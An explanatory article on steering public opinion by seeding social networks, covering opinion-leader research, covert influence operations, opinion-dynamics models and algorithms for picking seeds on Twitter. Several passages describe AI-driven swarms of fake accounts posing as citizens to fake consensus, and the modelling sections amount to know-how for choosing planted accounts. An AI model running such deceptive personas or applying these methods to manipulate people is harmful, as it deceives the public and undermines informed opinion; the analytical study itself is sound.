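# Steering public opinion by seeding a social network: how well it works, when it is wrong and how it is governed

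## What is opinion seeding, and who does it?

Opinion seeding means winning over, paying or planting a few members of a social network so that their influence spreads to people the campaign never approached. Drug companies do it by courting doctors whom other doctors listen to. Advertisers do it by sponsoring celebrities, and governments have done it by having operators pose online as ordinary citizens of another country. They all assume that people take many of their views from one another, so influencing a few people and letting the effect spread can cost less than addressing everybody. Researchers still dispute how often this works.

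### Agents, ties and opinions

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions change as people influence one another. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), defines an opinion as a subjective view that depends on the holder's perception and judgement. Whether a new town hall cost too much is a matter of opinion, unlike the amount it cost.

Researchers model the population as a network of agents. An agent may be a person, an account, or an AI program that reads and posts on its own. A tie runs from one agent to another when the first can influence the second. Many ties run only one way. A singer, for example, may have a million followers and follow none of them back. In symbols, a_ij is 1 if a tie runs from agent i to agent j and 0 otherwise, and x_i(t) is agent i's opinion at time t. That opinion may be a yes or no, as in a referendum, a step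 on a survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or any number between −1 and 1.

Starnini and colleagues describe several ways a listener may respond to a message. Under assimilation, she moves towards the speaker's opinion. Under distancing, she moves away from it. Under directional updating, any message in favour makes her more favourable, whatever she thought before. If a keen supporter of a new tax hears from a lukewarm one, assimilation makes her less keen, while distancing or directional updating makes her keener. A campaign that puts moderate voices among enthusiasts is relying on one of these mechanisms, perhaps without knowing which.

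People also don't always say what they think. An agent's private opinion is what it thinks, and its expressed opinion is what it says or shows to others. A negotiator may overstate her position as an opening bid, while someone who holds a taboo view may tone it down or say nothing. When people who feel outnumbered go quiet, their side looks smaller, and so more of them go quiet. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the "spiral of silence". A secret ballot can then produce an unexpected result. Influence travels through what people express, so a seeding campaign may change what people in a town say without changing how they vote.

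### Persuaded, paid and planted seeds

A seed is an agent whom a campaign persuades, pays or plants at the start so that influence spreads from there.

A persuaded seed comes to hold the view sincerely. For example, a sales representative may convince a doctor to try a new antibiotic, which she then recommends to colleagues because it worked for her patients. She has a reputation that the company could not have built, but the company does not control her. She may describe the drug in her own words, forget to mention it, or change her mind after a month of poor results.

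A paid seed gets something in return for speaking, such as a fee, a discount or a job. A familiar example is a footballer who praises a brand of boots under contract. He may like the boots, but his followers cannot tell how much the money influences his praise, and they may not know that he is paid.

A planted seed joins the network to spread the message, usually under a false identity. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. The operators posed as Americans of various backgrounds and generated posts against building data centres in the United States. Operators control everything a planted account posts, but the account starts with no reputation, so they try to borrow one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a self-described expert institute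 whose website listed famous scholars. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Real campaigns mix these kinds. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appear to have run through a fabricated identity. The centre was a plant, but the local people it recruited were sincere employees who did real research and apparently had no idea who was behind the job.

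The kinds of seeding differ in what full disclosure would reveal to the audience. It would reveal little beyond a sales visit in the case of the persuaded doctor, a financial interest in the case of the footballer, and a speaker who does not exist in the case of the planted account. How much concealment turns influence into manipulation is an ethical question, but seeding need not be secret. A health ministry that openly asks trusted local figures to recommend a vaccine is also seeding.

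### From opinion leaders to AI agents

The idea that conversation spreads opinion dates back at least to the 1890s, when the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde argued that newspapers matter because they feed people's conversations. Katz (2022) discusses Tarde in *His Master's Voice*, a lecture on the work he did with his teacher Paul Lazarsfeld. Lazarsfeld was surprised to reach much the same view from interviews. In the 1940s, he and his colleagues published a study in which they had interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town repeatedly during a presidential campaign. Few voters changed their minds. Those who did credited other people as often as they credited radio or newspapers, and the people they credited seemed to follow the news more closely than they did.

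This suggested a chain with two links, from the media to attentive people and from attentive people to everyone else. Lazarsfeld's group called it the two-step flow. It was still a hypothesis, because the voters had classified themselves as influencers or influenced. In a later study in Decatur, Illinois, the researchers asked women how they made decisions about food, fashion, films and politics, then followed up with the people they had talked to. Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in 1955. They defined opinion leaders as people who were apt to sway those immediately around them. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, found this definition still in use half a century later. It does not cover politicians or television stars. In Decatur, opinion leaders included, for instance, young women whose taste in clothes older women followed. In *The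 Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz judged that successive studies had largely supported the hypothesis while refining it a good deal.

Pfizer, the drug company, invited the group to find out how doctors decide to adopt a new medicine. The researchers interviewed doctors in four Midwestern towns, asked them to name their closest colleagues, and searched pharmacy records for the date on which each doctor first prescribed a particular new antibiotic. The doctors whom colleagues named most often adopted it earliest, and doctors who were friends tended to adopt it close together. Among doctors with friends in the profession, the drug took off after a slow start, but among isolated doctors it did not. The pattern fits influence between colleagues but does not prove it, because friends may resemble each other to begin with or see the same sales representative. Katz's team found that doctors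 usually first heard about the drug from the representative.

Katz later listed corrections to the original two-step model. People tend to be influenced more by equals than by superiors, and they mostly switch between influencing and being influenced. Influence probably passes through more than two steps. Some people belong to no network through which such influence could pass, and opinion leaders may lead resistance to a change as readily as they lead the change.

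Watts and Dodds raised a more basic difficulty. It is well documented that some people sway those around them, but this does not show that a special few direct the opinion of a whole public, and the two-step flow theory never specified how they would. In their computer simulations, under most conditions, large cascades came from easily influenced people influencing one another, and highly influential people mattered only modestly more than average ones. Watts and Dodds call their models neither realistic nor exhaustive, so the results do not refute the older idea. But anyone who pays extra for well-connected seeds should explain why the connections would help.

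Marketers had meanwhile taken up the idea eagerly and without much caution. Their standard success story is Hotmail, a free email service that added a line of advertising with its web address to every message its users sent. It grew from nothing to 12 million users in 18 months on a tiny advertising budget. Hotmail's users don't fit neatly into the three kinds of seed, because the company had won them over as customers and they then spread its message without deciding to. People called the method viral marketing because the message spreads like an epidemic. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), two computer scientists, Domingos and Richardson, worked out how to calculate what a customer's influence is worth. A customer's intrinsic value is the profit that a firm expects from selling to her, less the cost of the offer. Her network value is the profit it expects from the people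 she will influence, and from those whom they influence in turn. A discount that costs the firm five dollars and brings in three dollars from her own purchases loses money by itself, but it is worth offering if it also brings in four dollars from her friends. Conversely, spending money on a good customer is wasteful if her friends were going to bring her in anyway. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, soon took up the mathematical problem of choosing the seeds from which influence spreads furthest.

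Domingos and Richardson also noted that many start-ups had spent heavily to "seed" a network and gone bankrupt when the spread never came.

Social media removed the need for the seed to be a real person. One operator could now run many accounts that repeated a message and approved of one another's posts, pushing the message up a platform's ranking, where real users would see it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call the result synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Until recently, the labour of writing posts and running accounts limited these operations, but language models reduce that labour. Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" for a set of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied voices, adapt to the responses they get, work across platforms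 and need little human oversight.

A New York Times investigation, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), found that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used freely downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of AI agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts on politics and current events. Officials and security researchers described the campaigns as crude, but the software handled every stage, including coordinating the messages.

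### What each actor controls

Steering opinion through a network involves choosing the seeds, the messages, and who sees what. Few actors control all three.

Platforms decide who sees what, an easily underrated power. Domingos and Richardson took their network of influence from a film recommendation site, where the users were mostly strangers. One user influenced another only when the first user's rating helped produce a recommendation that the second one saw. On such a site, the ranking system creates the ties between users, so whoever changes the ranking changes the network without persuading anybody. Advertisers have to buy a share of that power. States without authority over a platform may instead try to manipulate its recommendation algorithms, which the Soufan Center's security briefing *War on Minds* (2026) lists among the ways state and non-state actors spread their material.

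| Actor | Choose seeds? | Choose messages? | Choose who sees what? | Plain example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Indirectly, by suggesting some accounts to users and removing others | Mostly not; they set rules for what others post | Yes, through ranking and recommendation | A film site decides whose ratings shape a user's recommendations |
| Advertisers and political campaigns | Yes, by persuading or paying people | Yes | In part, by buying placement and picking audiences that the platform offers | Hotmail puts its advertisement in every email its users send |
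| States | Yes, openly or with planted accounts | Yes | Directly where they control a platform; elsewhere by gaming its ranking | Operators probably based in China pose as Americans who oppose data centres |

The rows overlap in practice. A government can buy advertisements like anyone else, and a platform's owner can post on his own platform.

### Reaching people and changing their opinions

A campaign can reach people without changing their opinions. Views, followers, shares and press mentions measure only reach. To show that opinions changed, a researcher has to know what the same people, or people like them, would have thought without the campaign, which usually requires a comparison group that never saw it. To show that seeding worked, the researcher also has to find changes beyond the seeds, among people the campaign did not approach, an effect called spillover.

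Public assessments of covert campaigns mostly measure reach. OpenAI's account of the sham institute reports low view counts for typical social media posts and roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of the operation's Telegram channels. It places the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) explains the scale as a six-level framework for describing how far an influence operation has spread. Category Three means that the campaign was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences, but the grade does not take into account how those audiences responded.

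The people who run such campaigns also judge them by the attention they get. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that operatives used ChatGPT to write accounts of their work for their superiors, boasting of stories that news outlets had picked up and of a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI found that campaigns which placed false stories in established media seemed to reach a wider audience than those which relied on fake social media accounts, though this finding is only about audience size. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that one Iranian campaign got nearly 100 articles into real outlets under the names of invented journalists. These operators had gone back to the first step of the two-step flow, the media.

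View counts can also understate a campaign's influence. Seeding is supposed to work through people who pass a message on, and platforms don't record what someone says to a colleague in a hospital corridor. Online reach, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a campaign had an effect.

The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation is the clearest case in which researchers looked at both who saw the content and whether it had an effect. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They do not call it a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. That is fair, but distrust is also a state of mind, so a claim that the operation produced it needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about votes. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion,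 and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

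## How far can a few fixed voices move a network in theory?

Studies of real campaigns often lack a comparison group. In a mathematical model, a researcher can always calculate where a network's opinions settle with and without a seed, and the difference is the seed's effect. That effect depends heavily on how people in the model respond to one another. In a network of five people, one seed can move the average opinion the whole way across the scale or not at all.

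In a simple example, five colleagues are discussing whether to move office. One of them, the hub, talks with each of the other four, who never talk among themselves. Every tie has a weight of 1. Opinions run from 0 (firmly against the move) to 1 (firmly in favour), and all five start at 0.

### Repeated averaging

In the DeGroot model, which dates from 1974, everyone repeatedly moves to the average of what they hear. Agent i's next opinion is

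x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t),

where w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose that the colleagues give equal weight to themselves and to everyone they talk with. The hub then averages five opinions in each round, and each outer colleague averages two.

Now a campaign wins over the hub, who jumps from 0 to 1 and afterwards averages like everyone else. After one round he falls to 1/5, because four of the five opinions in his average were 0, while the others rise to 1/2. After two rounds he is at 0.44 and they are at 0.35. After three rounds he is at 0.368 and they are at 0.395. The swings shrink until all five agree.

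The opinion the office settles on can be calculated without following each round of averaging. Multiplying each person's opinion by the number of opinions that person averages (5 for the hub, 2 for each of the others) and adding the results gives a total that averaging never changes. Five times the hub's next opinion is the sum of all five current opinions, and twice an outer colleague's next opinion is her own current opinion plus the hub's. Added together, these count the hub's current opinion five times and everyone else's twice, which is the same total. If the campaign wins over the hub, the total starts at 5 × 1 = 5. Once everybody holds the same opinion c, it equals (5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)c = 13c, so c = 5/13, or about 0.38. If the campaign wins over an outer colleague instead, the total starts at 2 and the office settles at 2/13, or about 0.15.

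The consensus is therefore a weighted average of the starting opinions, with weights that come from the network. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) shows that when ties run both ways and people weigh their contacts equally, an agent's influence on the consensus is proportional to its number of ties. In this model, all agents give themselves the same fixed weight, however many contacts they have, so the hub's influence is 1/2 rather than 5/13. If nobody gave any weight to their own opinion, the office would never reach a consensus, because the hub would move to the others' 0 while they moved to his 1, and they would keep swapping forever.

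A network may also take too long to get there. When everybody hears everybody, Ghaderi and Srikant find that the time needed stays roughly constant as the population grows. On a ring, where each person hears only two neighbours, it grows with the square of the population, so a ring of 10,000 people needs about 10,000 times as long as a ring of 100. Both networks end at the plain average of the starting opinions, but an election would come long before the large ring arrived. The order reverses in a model where people choose between two options rather than a point on a scale. There, as Ghaderi and Srikant note, Ellison found that a ring switches quickly and a fully connected group very slowly. (Two-option models are also where the idea of a critical mass belongs.)

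### A private view that persists

"In the real world consensus is usually not reached," the sociologist David Krackhardt objected, in a passage that Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, quote against models of this sort. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, allows for lasting disagreement. As *Countering Election Sway* (2025) sets it out, each agent has, besides its expressed opinion z_i, an innate opinion s_i, a private view that never changes. In every round an agent's expressed opinion becomes the average of its innate opinion and what its contacts express:

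z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij).

Bindel and colleagues show that this is an agent's best choice if it dislikes both departing from its own view and disagreeing with its contacts, and its discomfort grows with the square of each gap.

Once expressed opinions stop changing, the rule rearranges into z_i + Σ_j w_ij (z_i − z_j) = s_i for each agent i. In matrix form, these equations are (I + L)z = s, so z = (I + L)^-1 s. Here s and z are the vectors of innate and expressed opinions, I is the identity matrix, and L is the network's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry of L is an agent's total tie weight, and each off-diagonal entry, in row i and column j, is minus the weight of the tie between i and j.

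Suppose the campaign changes the hub's innate opinion to 1. Call his expressed opinion h and each outer colleague's a. The rule gives 5h = 1 + 4a and 2a = h. Substitution gives 5h = 1 + 2h, so h = 1/3 and a = 1/6. The average is (1/3 + 4/6)/5 = 1/5. If the campaign changes an outer colleague's innate opinion instead, she ends at 7/12, the hub at 1/6 and the other three at 1/12 each. The average is again 1/5.

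This holds for any network whose ties are equally strong in both directions. When the equations for all the agents are added up, the gaps z_i − z_j cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The expressed opinions therefore add up to the same total as the innate ones. The hub reaches four people but also listens to four, so his private view makes up only a fifth of what he says, against half for an outer colleague, and this exactly offsets his wider reach. Individual opinions still depend on who is persuaded. A persuaded hub leaves everybody a little less opposed, whereas a persuaded outer colleague comes out in favour but hardly shifts the other three outer colleagues, whom she never talks to.

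Online, people often follow others who don't follow them back. Bindel and colleagues describe a celebrity with an innate opinion of 1 whom everyone follows and who follows nobody. The celebrity keeps expressing 1, and her followers, whose innate opinion is 0, express 1/2. With four followers, the average expressed opinion is 3/5. If the celebrity's innate opinion were 0 instead, persuading one follower to hold 1 would raise the average by only 1/10, because that follower would express 1/2 and nobody follows her. If the celebrity with an innate opinion of 1 follows even one fan, her expressed opinion drops to 2/3 and every follower's drops to 1/3.

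People also differ in how firmly they hold their private views. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent a resistance α_i, the weight of its own innate opinion in the opinion it expresses. In one example, the hub of a star-shaped network is privately in favour but has almost no resistance, so it expresses the opposition of the agents around it. Changing one outer agent's private view to 1 (in favour) adds only about 1 to the sum of expressed opinions, while raising the hub's resistance to the maximum brings nearly everyone over without changing any private view. If instead everyone is privately opposed and the hub has maximum resistance, changing people's resistance achieves nothing, but changing the hub's private view converts the whole network.

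Abebe and colleagues use a random walk to explain a person's expressed opinion. The walk starts at that person. At each person i, it stops with probability α_i and otherwise moves to a random contact. The expressed opinion is the innate opinion of the person at whom the walk stops, averaged over many such walks. Changing a seed's innate opinion therefore affects others in proportion to how often their walks stop at the seed.

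In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a push that changes what somebody says for one round, but not their innate opinion, has no lasting effect. If the hub says 1 in a single round while all innate opinions stay at 0, he is back to about 0.01 ten rounds later. Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024) prove more generally, in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, that starting opinions have no effect on where the network ends up if people give any weight to a steady outside signal, such as the media or their own fixed predisposition. The lasting 5/13 in the DeGroot office depended on nobody having such an anchor.

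### Voices that never change

A stubborn agent influences others but never changes its own opinion. Committed activists and bots can behave this way. In the DeGroot office, a hub who stays at 1 moves each outer colleague half of the remaining distance in every round, to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so everybody approaches 1. An outer colleague who stays at 1 eventually has the same effect, because at any lower resting point somebody would still be hearing an opinion above her own. This takes much longer, as the average of the other four passes 0.9 after 28 rounds, compared with 4 rounds for a fixed hub.

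In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, listeners' private views keep them from fully adopting the fixed opinion. If the hub always says 1, each outer colleague says the average of the hub's 1 and their own private 0, and the office average is (1 + 4 × 1/2)/5 = 3/5. If an outer colleague always says 1 instead, the hub's expressed opinion h and the opinion a of each of the other three outer colleagues satisfy 5h = 1 + 3a and 2a = h, so h = 2/7 and a = 1/7. The office average is then (1 + 2/7 + 3/7)/5 = 12/35, about 0.34.

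| What happens to the seed | Final average if the seed is the hub | Final average if the seed is an outer colleague |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot: moves to 1 once | 5/13 | 2/13 |
| DeGroot: stays at 1 for ever | 1 | 1 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen: says 1 once | 0 | 0 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen: innate opinion becomes 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen: says 1 for ever | 3/5 | 12/35 |

The hub's position is an advantage again in the last row because he has stopped listening. A hub who is only persuaded expresses an opinion of 1/3, since his colleagues talk him down. To express 1 in spite of them, he would need an innate opinion of 3, which is off the scale but would indeed produce an average of 3/5. An outer colleague would need only 12/7. A fixed voice thus acts like a person persuaded to an impossible degree, and the gain is largest for someone who would otherwise have listened to many others.

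These gains are in expressed opinion only. If they voted by their private views, the hub's four listeners would all still reject the move.

Ghaderi and Srikant describe the equilibrium as an electrical circuit, and Hunter and Zaman (2018) draw the same analogy from a different model in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*. Opinions correspond to voltages and ties to wires, with heavier ties conducting better. A stubborn agent corresponds to a battery terminal held at a fixed voltage. At equilibrium, the current into each ordinary agent equals the current out, which means that the pulls on that agent balance.

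In the Friedkin-Johnsen office, each colleague also has a wire to the ground, at 0 volts, with one unit of resistance. If one outer colleague is held at 1 volt, current flows through one unit of resistance to the hub and then has four paths to the ground. The hub's own wire has one unit of resistance, and the paths through the other three colleagues have two units each. The four conductances add up to 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 5/2, so the hub sits at 1/(1 + 5/2) = 2/7 volts, as before. The DeGroot office has no ground wires, so no current can flow and every point in the circuit rises to the battery's 1 volt.

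*A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* (2019) shows that a single stubborn agent shifts an existing consensus, while two with opposite views prevent one from forming. In the DeGroot office, if one outer colleague is fixed at 1 and another at 0, everyone else ends at 1/2. With two fixed at 1 and one at 0, the others end at 2/3. If the hub is fixed at 0, an outer colleague fixed at 1 moves nobody. Ghaderi and Srikant show that once some agents are stubborn, everyone's final opinion is a mix of the stubborn agents' opinions, and the others' starting opinions have no effect.

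Hunter and Zaman studied what happens when ordinary people become harder to persuade over time, as psychologists have documented. They found that the equilibrium still depends only on the network and the stubborn agents, provided that people do not harden too quickly. Suppose a listener starts at 0, hears only a voice at 1, and gives successive posts a weight of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Her opinion is the average of her starting view and everything she has heard, and it slowly approaches 1. If the weights instead shrink as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, she never gets past 1/2, however many posts she hears. The proof also assumes that people's posts reflect their opinions accurately on average, which is not true of someone who tones down an unpopular opinion every time she posts.

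### People who ignore distant views

So far everyone has listened to all their contacts, however much their opinions differed. In the bounded confidence model, an agent averages only those opinions that lie within a fixed distance of its own, called the confidence radius. If the radius is below 1, a hub in the office who always says 1 has no effect on colleagues at 0, because they leave his opinion out of their averages.

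The rule can also split a population without outside influence. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) work through an example of six people with starting opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and a radius of 0.2. After six rounds, the six people have formed two groups of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67, which are too far apart to influence each other.

To move such people, a campaigner must first say something they will listen to. Hegselmann and colleagues formalise this as the campaign problem. Eleven voters start with opinions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each has a confidence radius of 0.15. Three parties stand at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and voters choose the nearest. The campaigner works for the middle party and wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 on election day. In each round the campaigner may state one opinion, sincere or not,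 and any voter within 0.15 of it averages it with the other opinions in their range.

Suppose the party first states its own position, 0.5. The voter at 0.2 is too far away to hear it. A statement of 0.35 is just close enough and moves that voter to 0.2375, but the voter at 0.4, who was already in the target zone, also hears it and slips back to 0.3875. A statement that helps with some voters may do damage among others, and each round changes which voters are in range for the next.

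Three of the 11 voters start in the zone. The best possible result is still 3 after one round, 4 after two, 5 after three, and 6 after four, five or six. With ten rounds the campaigner can win all 11. For seven, eight and nine rounds, Hegselmann and colleagues could show only that at least 8 is possible. A genetic algorithm, which builds new campaigns from the best of the old ones, never won more than 9 voters in ten rounds. The researchers had picked the numbers in a seminar because they looked simple, and they expected to solve the problem quickly and move on to larger ones.

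The same problem took seconds to solve under DeGroot's rule, and the campaigner had little effect. With equal weights, all eleven voters move to a common opinion near the middle in the first round, whatever the campaigner says. Bounded confidence is harder because a voter abruptly starts or stops trusting a source when the gap between their opinions crosses the confidence radius. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic made one campaign seem to win 10 voters, when exact fractions showed that it won 4.

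Extra rounds do not always help either. In one example with randomly drawn starting opinions, the best campaign won five voters in two rounds, only three in three rounds, and seven in four. But Hegselmann and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, a campaigner can bring everybody into the zone if all voters and the zone lie far enough from the ends of the scale. Their guarantee assumes that the campaigner knows every voter's exact opinion, and for eleven voters and a radius of 0.15 it takes about 155 rounds. They do not claim that their results carry over to real campaigns, only that this simple rule is enough to produce such effects.

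### One bot among people who forget

Bots are the simplest case of a fixed voice, since they can repeat themselves for ever. In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026) study when a single bot can shift a network whose members remember only part of what they have heard. In their model, everyone says yes or no in each round, and each person remembers M past statements from each contact. Each contact gives the person a leaning towards yes of c1 + c2 × (the number of remembered yeses from that contact), and the person's chance of saying yes is the weighted average of these leanings.

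Without a bot, everybody ends up saying yes with the same probability p*. A person then remembers on average M × p* yeses from each contact, so p* = c1 + c2 × M × p*, which gives p* = c1/(1 − c2M). With c1 = 0.05, c2 = 0.1 and a memory of M = 5 statements, p* is 0.1. A longer memory raises p*, but the shape of the network has no effect on it.

Singh and colleagues model a bot that says yes with a fixed probability, which they call its strength. They prove that, on any network, one bot raises everybody's probability of saying yes if and only if its strength exceeds p*. In their simulations, the bot took a fifth of everyone's attention. A bot with a strength of 0.8 raised the common probability of saying yes from 0.1 to about 0.33, and one with a strength of 0.05 lowered it to about 0.08.

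The bot replaces some of what people would have heard from one another, so it makes them say yes more often if it says yes more often than they do, and less often if it says yes less often. A bot that says yes 60% of the time would therefore lower the rate in a community that says yes 70% of the time. The threshold determines only the direction of the shift, while the size depends on the network. A bot just above the threshold with a single listener would raise everybody only slightly. If everybody else listens only to one hub, and a bot of strength 0.8 gets a fifth of the hub's attention, the formulas put the hub at 0.33 and the others at 0.22. If the bot also gets a fifth of the others' attention, they reach 0.33 as well.

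Two bots can cancel each other out only if one says yes more often than p* and the other less often, and the ratio between their shares of attention is the same for everyone they reach. If p* is 0.1, a bot that always says yes is 0.9 above the threshold, while one that almost never does is at most 0.1 below it. The second bot would need about nine times as much of people's attention to cancel out the first. A campaign for an unpopular position therefore starts with an advantage over an automated rebuttal, at least in this model.

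The theorem assumes that people have identical baselines and are equally responsive. Singh and colleagues also simulated ten people who differed in both. A bot of strength 0.5 with a fifth of everyone's attention raised their probabilities by 0.04 to 0.07, but there is no general formula for such cases in their work.

### How much the data can settle

How far a few fixed voices can move a network depends mainly on whether people have a private view that anchors them, whether the seeds change their own opinions in response to others, whether people ignore views far from their own, and whether anyone pushes in the opposite direction. The evidence on these points is too imprecise to select a model. Hunter and Zaman cite a long line of research finding that people's party loyalties and ideology change easily in early adulthood and much less later on. This makes some kind of anchor plausible,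 but it does not show that people average their private view with their friends' opinions, let alone in fixed proportions.

Calculations on real networks are limited evidence of persuasion, because the ties are real but the changes in opinion come from a model. Hunter and Zaman took Twitter networks of tens of thousands of people and calculated that a few stubborn agents could shift opinions noticeably. Abebe and colleagues used a Twitter network with estimated opinions about an election in Delhi. In both cases, nobody observed the users changing their minds. Algorithms for choosing seeds call for the same caution, because they usually assume a rule for how people influence each other.

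Averaging also assumes that listeners always move toward the opinions they hear. If a fixed seed's persistence instead pushes some people away, the calculation that predicts complete conversion may get the direction of their change wrong.

Measurement is part of the difficulty. Starnini and colleagues point out that large datasets often give only indirect or biased information about opinions, and that the effort to tie models to data is still under way. Even direct questions are imprecise. The European Social Survey asks people to place many of their attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its steps are 0.1 wide, so it cannot distinguish a confidence radius of 0.11 from one of 0.19, and far smaller differences decided who won in the campaign problem.

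Some predictions still differ enough to test. A single push shifts opinions permanently in a DeGroot population, but in a Friedkin-Johnsen population they drift back. If a voice persists unopposed, DeGroot listeners eventually agree with it, while Friedkin-Johnsen listeners move only part of the way. To test these predictions, a researcher would have to measure the same people, seeded and unseeded, several times, including long after the campaign had stopped. Repeated measurement is easier with populations of language-model agents, but they may not respond as people do.

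## How much does it matter whom the campaign picks?

In an office of five, a campaign can try every possible seed, but choosing 100 people from a network of 81,043 Twitter users allows more than 10^332 combinations. In 2003, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos gave the problem of choosing seeds its standard form, which is to find the k people who will together reach the most others on average, given a network and a rule for how influence spreads. They proved that this problem, known as influence maximisation, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

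### Choosing one seed at a time

The usual workaround is a greedy algorithm. It picks the best single seed, then the person who adds the most to that seed, and so on until the budget runs out.

A greedy algorithm can miss the best pair of seeds. Suppose Ann would reach people 1, 2, 3 and 4, Bea would reach 1, 2 and 5, and Cal would reach 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm picks Ann first because she reaches the most people. Adding either Bea or Cal then brings in only one more person, for a total of five, whereas Bea and Cal together would reach six.

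The loss has a limit if returns diminish. Write f(S) for the number of people whom a set of seeds S reaches on average. The function f is submodular if a new seed x never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B) whenever B contains A and x is not in B.

This happens in the Friedkin-Johnsen office. An outer colleague who always says 1 raises the average expressed opinion by 12/35, or about 0.34, if she is the first seed. If the hub already always says 1, she raises it by only 1/10, because the hub has already moved her halfway to 1.

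Suppose the best possible set of k seeds reaches M people, and the greedy algorithm has so far reached f(S). Adding all k of the best seeds to S would bring the total to at least M, so their separate gains must add up to at least M − f(S). One of them must therefore be worth at least 1/k of the gap, and the algorithm's next pick is at least as good as that one. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of M. That is 1/4 for two seeds, about 0.35 for ten, and never more than 1/e, or about 0.37. Greedy choice therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best result. (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978.)

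Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020) recount in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* that Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas studied seeding in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. They showed that when seeds keep expressing a fixed opinion, finding the ones that raise expressed opinions most is NP-hard, but choosing them greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. If a campaign only changes innate opinions and ties are equally strong in both directions, the total rises by the same amount whoever the seeds are.

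### A hundred targets on Twitter

Hunter and Zaman applied greedy choice to two real networks. They added a planted account to each and asked which users should follow it. The account always expresses an opinion of 1 and posts as often as the average user. Ordinary users average what they read, as in the model of hardening opinions described earlier.

A campaign might aim to raise the average opinion, or to bring as many people as possible above 0.5, where they might vote or buy. Raising the average has provably diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee applies. The guarantee doesn't cover the second goal, because a later target can add more than an earlier one. If a user starts at 0.3 and each of two targets would lift her opinion by 0.15, the first takes her only to 0.45, but the second takes her to 0.6.

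Hunter and Zaman used 27 million tweets about Brexit from 104,755 users, beginning in September 2018, and 3.2 million tweets about the Gilets Jaunes, the French protest movement, from 40,456 users in early 2019. To estimate opinions, they trained a neural network on tweets by people who had strongly partisan hashtags in their profiles. It was 86% accurate on Brexit test tweets and 83% accurate on the French ones. They treated users as stubborn if their tweets had an average opinion score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

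Checking every user at every step can take weeks on a very large network, so the algorithm checked only the 1,000 users with the highest harmonic influence centrality. This centrality measures how much everyone else's average opinion would rise if a user switched from always saying 0 to always saying 1.

| With 100 targets | Brexit | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are not stubborn | 81,043 | 38,483 |
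| Above 0.5 at the start | about 6,000 (7.4%) | about 28,000 (73.7%) |
| Moved above 0.5 | 1,197 (1.5%) | 403 (1.0%) |
| Moved, as a share of those who started below | about 1.6% | about 4% |

The Brexit campaign gains about 12 people per target and the French one about four. Hunter and Zaman suspect that the French campaign gains fewer because most users were already above the line. The last row, calculated from their figures, supports this: the French campaign wins over a larger share of the people who were still below the line. The counts can include the targets, so the spillover to other people is at least 1,097 in the Brexit network and 303 in the French one.

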